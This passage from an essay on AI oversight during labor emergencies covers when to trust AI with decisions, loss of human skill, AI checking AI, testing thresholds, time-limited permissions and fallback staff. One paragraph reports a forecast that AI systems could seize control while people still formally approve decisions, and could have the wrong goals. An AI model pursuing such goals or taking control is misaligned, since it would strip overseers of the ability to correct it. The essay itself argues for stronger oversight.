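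The reasoning is valid if the numbers are right, but a crisis makes them harder to get right. Careful testing might have shown that the 10 percent should be 30, but there's no longer time for it. The comparison also leaves out other options, such as a ceasefire or a limited handover that people can reverse. After the 1981 strike, the Federal Aviation Administration also had the option of letting fewer planes fly.

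The AI Futures Project expects powerful actors to trust AI systems too early but wait too long to let them make decisions. The systems might then be able to seize control while people still insist on approving choices that the systems would make better. Kokotajlo is not confident in this prediction, and thinks such a period might even make sense, because a system could be safe to trust but have the wrong goals.

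Critics question whether the terms have a definite meaning. Onni, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, calls them "slippery". If handing over trust is a matter of degree, nobody can disprove a prediction that it will happen in a given year until everyone agrees where the line is. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, but few people would say that its shareholders had therefore "handed off trust" to the employees. Onni also doubts that anyone will ever make a decision that feels like handing over trust.

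Onni would rather ask how much oversight there is, how well the checks are designed, and whether power sits with one AI or with several competing ones. These questions come close to measuring the oversight gap, and they are more useful in a labor shock, where the handover is likely to consist of many small permissions. Kokotajlo replied that the terms are falsifiable but agreed that it would be nice if they were easier to measure.

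Counting how often people reject an AI's recommendations can partly measure how far they have handed decisions over to it. But if they reject none, the advice may be excellent or nobody may be reading it. An employer could check whether people are reading it by mixing in a few deliberately bad recommendations.

### Losing the ability to take work back

People who have handed work over to AI may later want it back, because the AI disappoints them or the emergency ends. By then they may have lost the skill. Reviewing a plan doesn't exercise the ability to produce one, and people learn to judge difficult work largely by doing it. The loss can go unnoticed while the AI performs well, because a reviewer can sound competent for years after losing the ability to do the job.

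Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. The experiments show that AI can hinder people from learning a skill, which is different from experts losing one. But an organization whose beginners don't learn will eventually run out of experts.

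An institution's skills also include its procedures and working relationships. The Federal Aviation Administration needed years to rebuild its workforce after 1981, even with a training system in place. An agency that closed its training program when it brought in AI would have a harder time rebuilding. Keeping the same positions would not help much if nobody in them had done the work for a decade.

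### Organizations still change slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast the technology improves. A new drug, for example, still has to go through clinical trials, however quickly AI finds it. If they are right, a shock may lead many people to try AI while changing much less about how they work.

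The software company's record supports them. It paid for its engineers' AI tools without limits and had announced a target, but output barely changed at the announcement. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they began using AI and grew further as they gained experience. Output took ten months to approach the target, and it hardly rose in older parts of the code. A hospital that suddenly loses its nurses can't expect a new system to do their work within days.

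The same record also weakens the argument, because human review was one of the things slowing the company down, and people did less of it as the volume grew. Some bottlenecks, such as twenty-year-old code, are hard to remove, but a checking step can disappear simply because people stop doing it. A shock may therefore leave companies with AI that is poorly supervised and not very productive.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how well AI does easily verified work and how well it does open-ended work. In one of their tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. To the extent that AI spreads first where results are easy to check, oversight should have less trouble keeping up. Employers can choose to start with such work in an ordinary year, but in an emergency they will start with whatever work they can't staff.

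### Machines that check machines

AI may also do part of the checking. In the example, people check 50 of the 400 outputs, and AI could check the other 350. Suppose 35 of these, or one in ten, contain an error. If the AI reviewer catches 60 percent of the errors, 14 get through. If it tends to miss the same things as the AI that wrote the outputs and catches only 20 percent, 28 get through. An employer can estimate how many errors get through by having people recheck a random sample of the outputs that the AI reviewer passed.

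The evidence on whether AI review relieves people is not very encouraging so far. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that those who had adopted AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace. They also worried about relying on it too much. This is a correlation, and teams that are already struggling may be the most likely to adopt AI review. Some organizations, including Debian, which produces a free operating system, and OWASP, a software security group, require a person to review every change.

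AI is probably most useful for sorting outputs, because when people can check only 50 out of 400, the hard part is finding the 40 that matter. Sorting with AI is still better than checking at random even if it misses some dangerous outputs, provided people also check a few of those it marks as harmless.

### What waiting costs

Delaying automation can also lead to deaths. Kapoor and colleagues point to the resistance to self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. In a hypothetical case where self-driving cars took over a tenth of the driving and halved the deaths in that tenth, each year of delay would mean about 2,000 more deaths. Nobody could tell afterwards which of the people killed would have lived.

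Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but they object to preserving existing arrangements as a goal in itself. An emergency strengthens their objection, since the alternative to an imperfect machine may be no service at all. An unmonitored patient is better off with a mediocre warning system, as long as the hospital doesn't treat a lack of alarms as a reason to send the last nurse elsewhere.

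### Safeguards to prepare in advance

Chatham House, a London policy institute, concludes from past crises that governments mostly activate arrangements they already have instead of inventing new ones. Negotiators had a draft agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants, years before countries adopted it as the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Likewise, in 2020 many American hospitals turned to a risk score that was already in their records software. So the safeguards that apply in a labor emergency will mostly be those written beforehand.

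The most valuable preparation is to test the system while there are still staff to compare it with. An employer could run AI silently alongside its staff, as Michigan Medicine did with its risk score before the pandemic, and record every case where the two disagree.

If a system makes no serious errors in n test cases, we can be 95 percent confident that its true rate of serious errors is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 cases without a serious error, and showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. An office that handles 120 cases a day would need 25 working days for the second test, which is easy in a quiet year but far too long during a strike.

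Tests also go out of date when suppliers update their models or a shock changes the cases, as Covid-19 did. Rehearsing the emergency with half the reviewers absent would help too. Chatham House recommends scenario exercises for governments, and a hospital could run one in an afternoon.

A *time-limited permission* lets people use a system that hasn't passed every test, but only until a fixed date or the end of the emergency. American drug law has a precedent. In March 2020 the Food and Drug Administration allowed doctors to give the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to some hospital patients with Covid-19. It revoked the permission eleven weeks later, after a large trial found no benefit. The permission was a mistake, but the agency could end it quickly because it was provisional.

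Without an end date, a temporary tool can easily become permanent, as may have happened at Montefiore. An expiry date requires whoever wants to keep the system to show that it works. The conditions for using it should also be agreed beforehand, such as staffing below a certain level, or managers could declare an emergency whenever they want one. Chatham House calls for similar safeguards on governments' emergency powers, including judicial limits and strict transparency. Even so, officials can renew a permission out of habit, and an expiry date doesn't help if nobody is left to do the work by hand.

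Appeals, which Manheim and Homewood class as remedial oversight, can correct mistakes quickly when people see the decision, as with England's exam grades, but they don't help a patient who never received a warning.

Appeals also take up reviewers' time. If 3 percent of the 400 outputs in the example lead to an appeal, and each appeal takes as long as two checks, appeals use the time for 24 of the 50 daily checks. An organization that promises appeals without setting staff aside for them, as YouTube did, will either break the promise or check even fewer outputs.

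Every other safeguard depends on having people who can take over, and these fallback staff need regular practice. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft in trouble. A hospital could likewise have its staff handle a share of cases without AI each month. The practice costs money and looks wasteful until the system fails, so managers will be tempted to cut it, particularly after a long run without trouble.

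A person who stays only to press "approve" cannot serve as a fallback. If too few capable people remain, it is safer to reduce the service, as the Federal Aviation Administration did.

Review afterwards depends on records kept during the emergency. Michigan Medicine kept its risk scores and its patients' outcomes, while Facebook gave up some of its measurements. At a minimum, an organization should save what the system decided, who checked it and what happened next. Chan and colleagues would also record how serious each defect was and how long it took people to find it.

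People who did not approve the rushed use of AI should review it. Chatham House suggests giving this job to an established institution after an international AI crisis. For a hospital or a state agency, an outside auditor could do it. The reviewers also need the power to stop the system, and a threshold, set before the emergency, for when they must do so.
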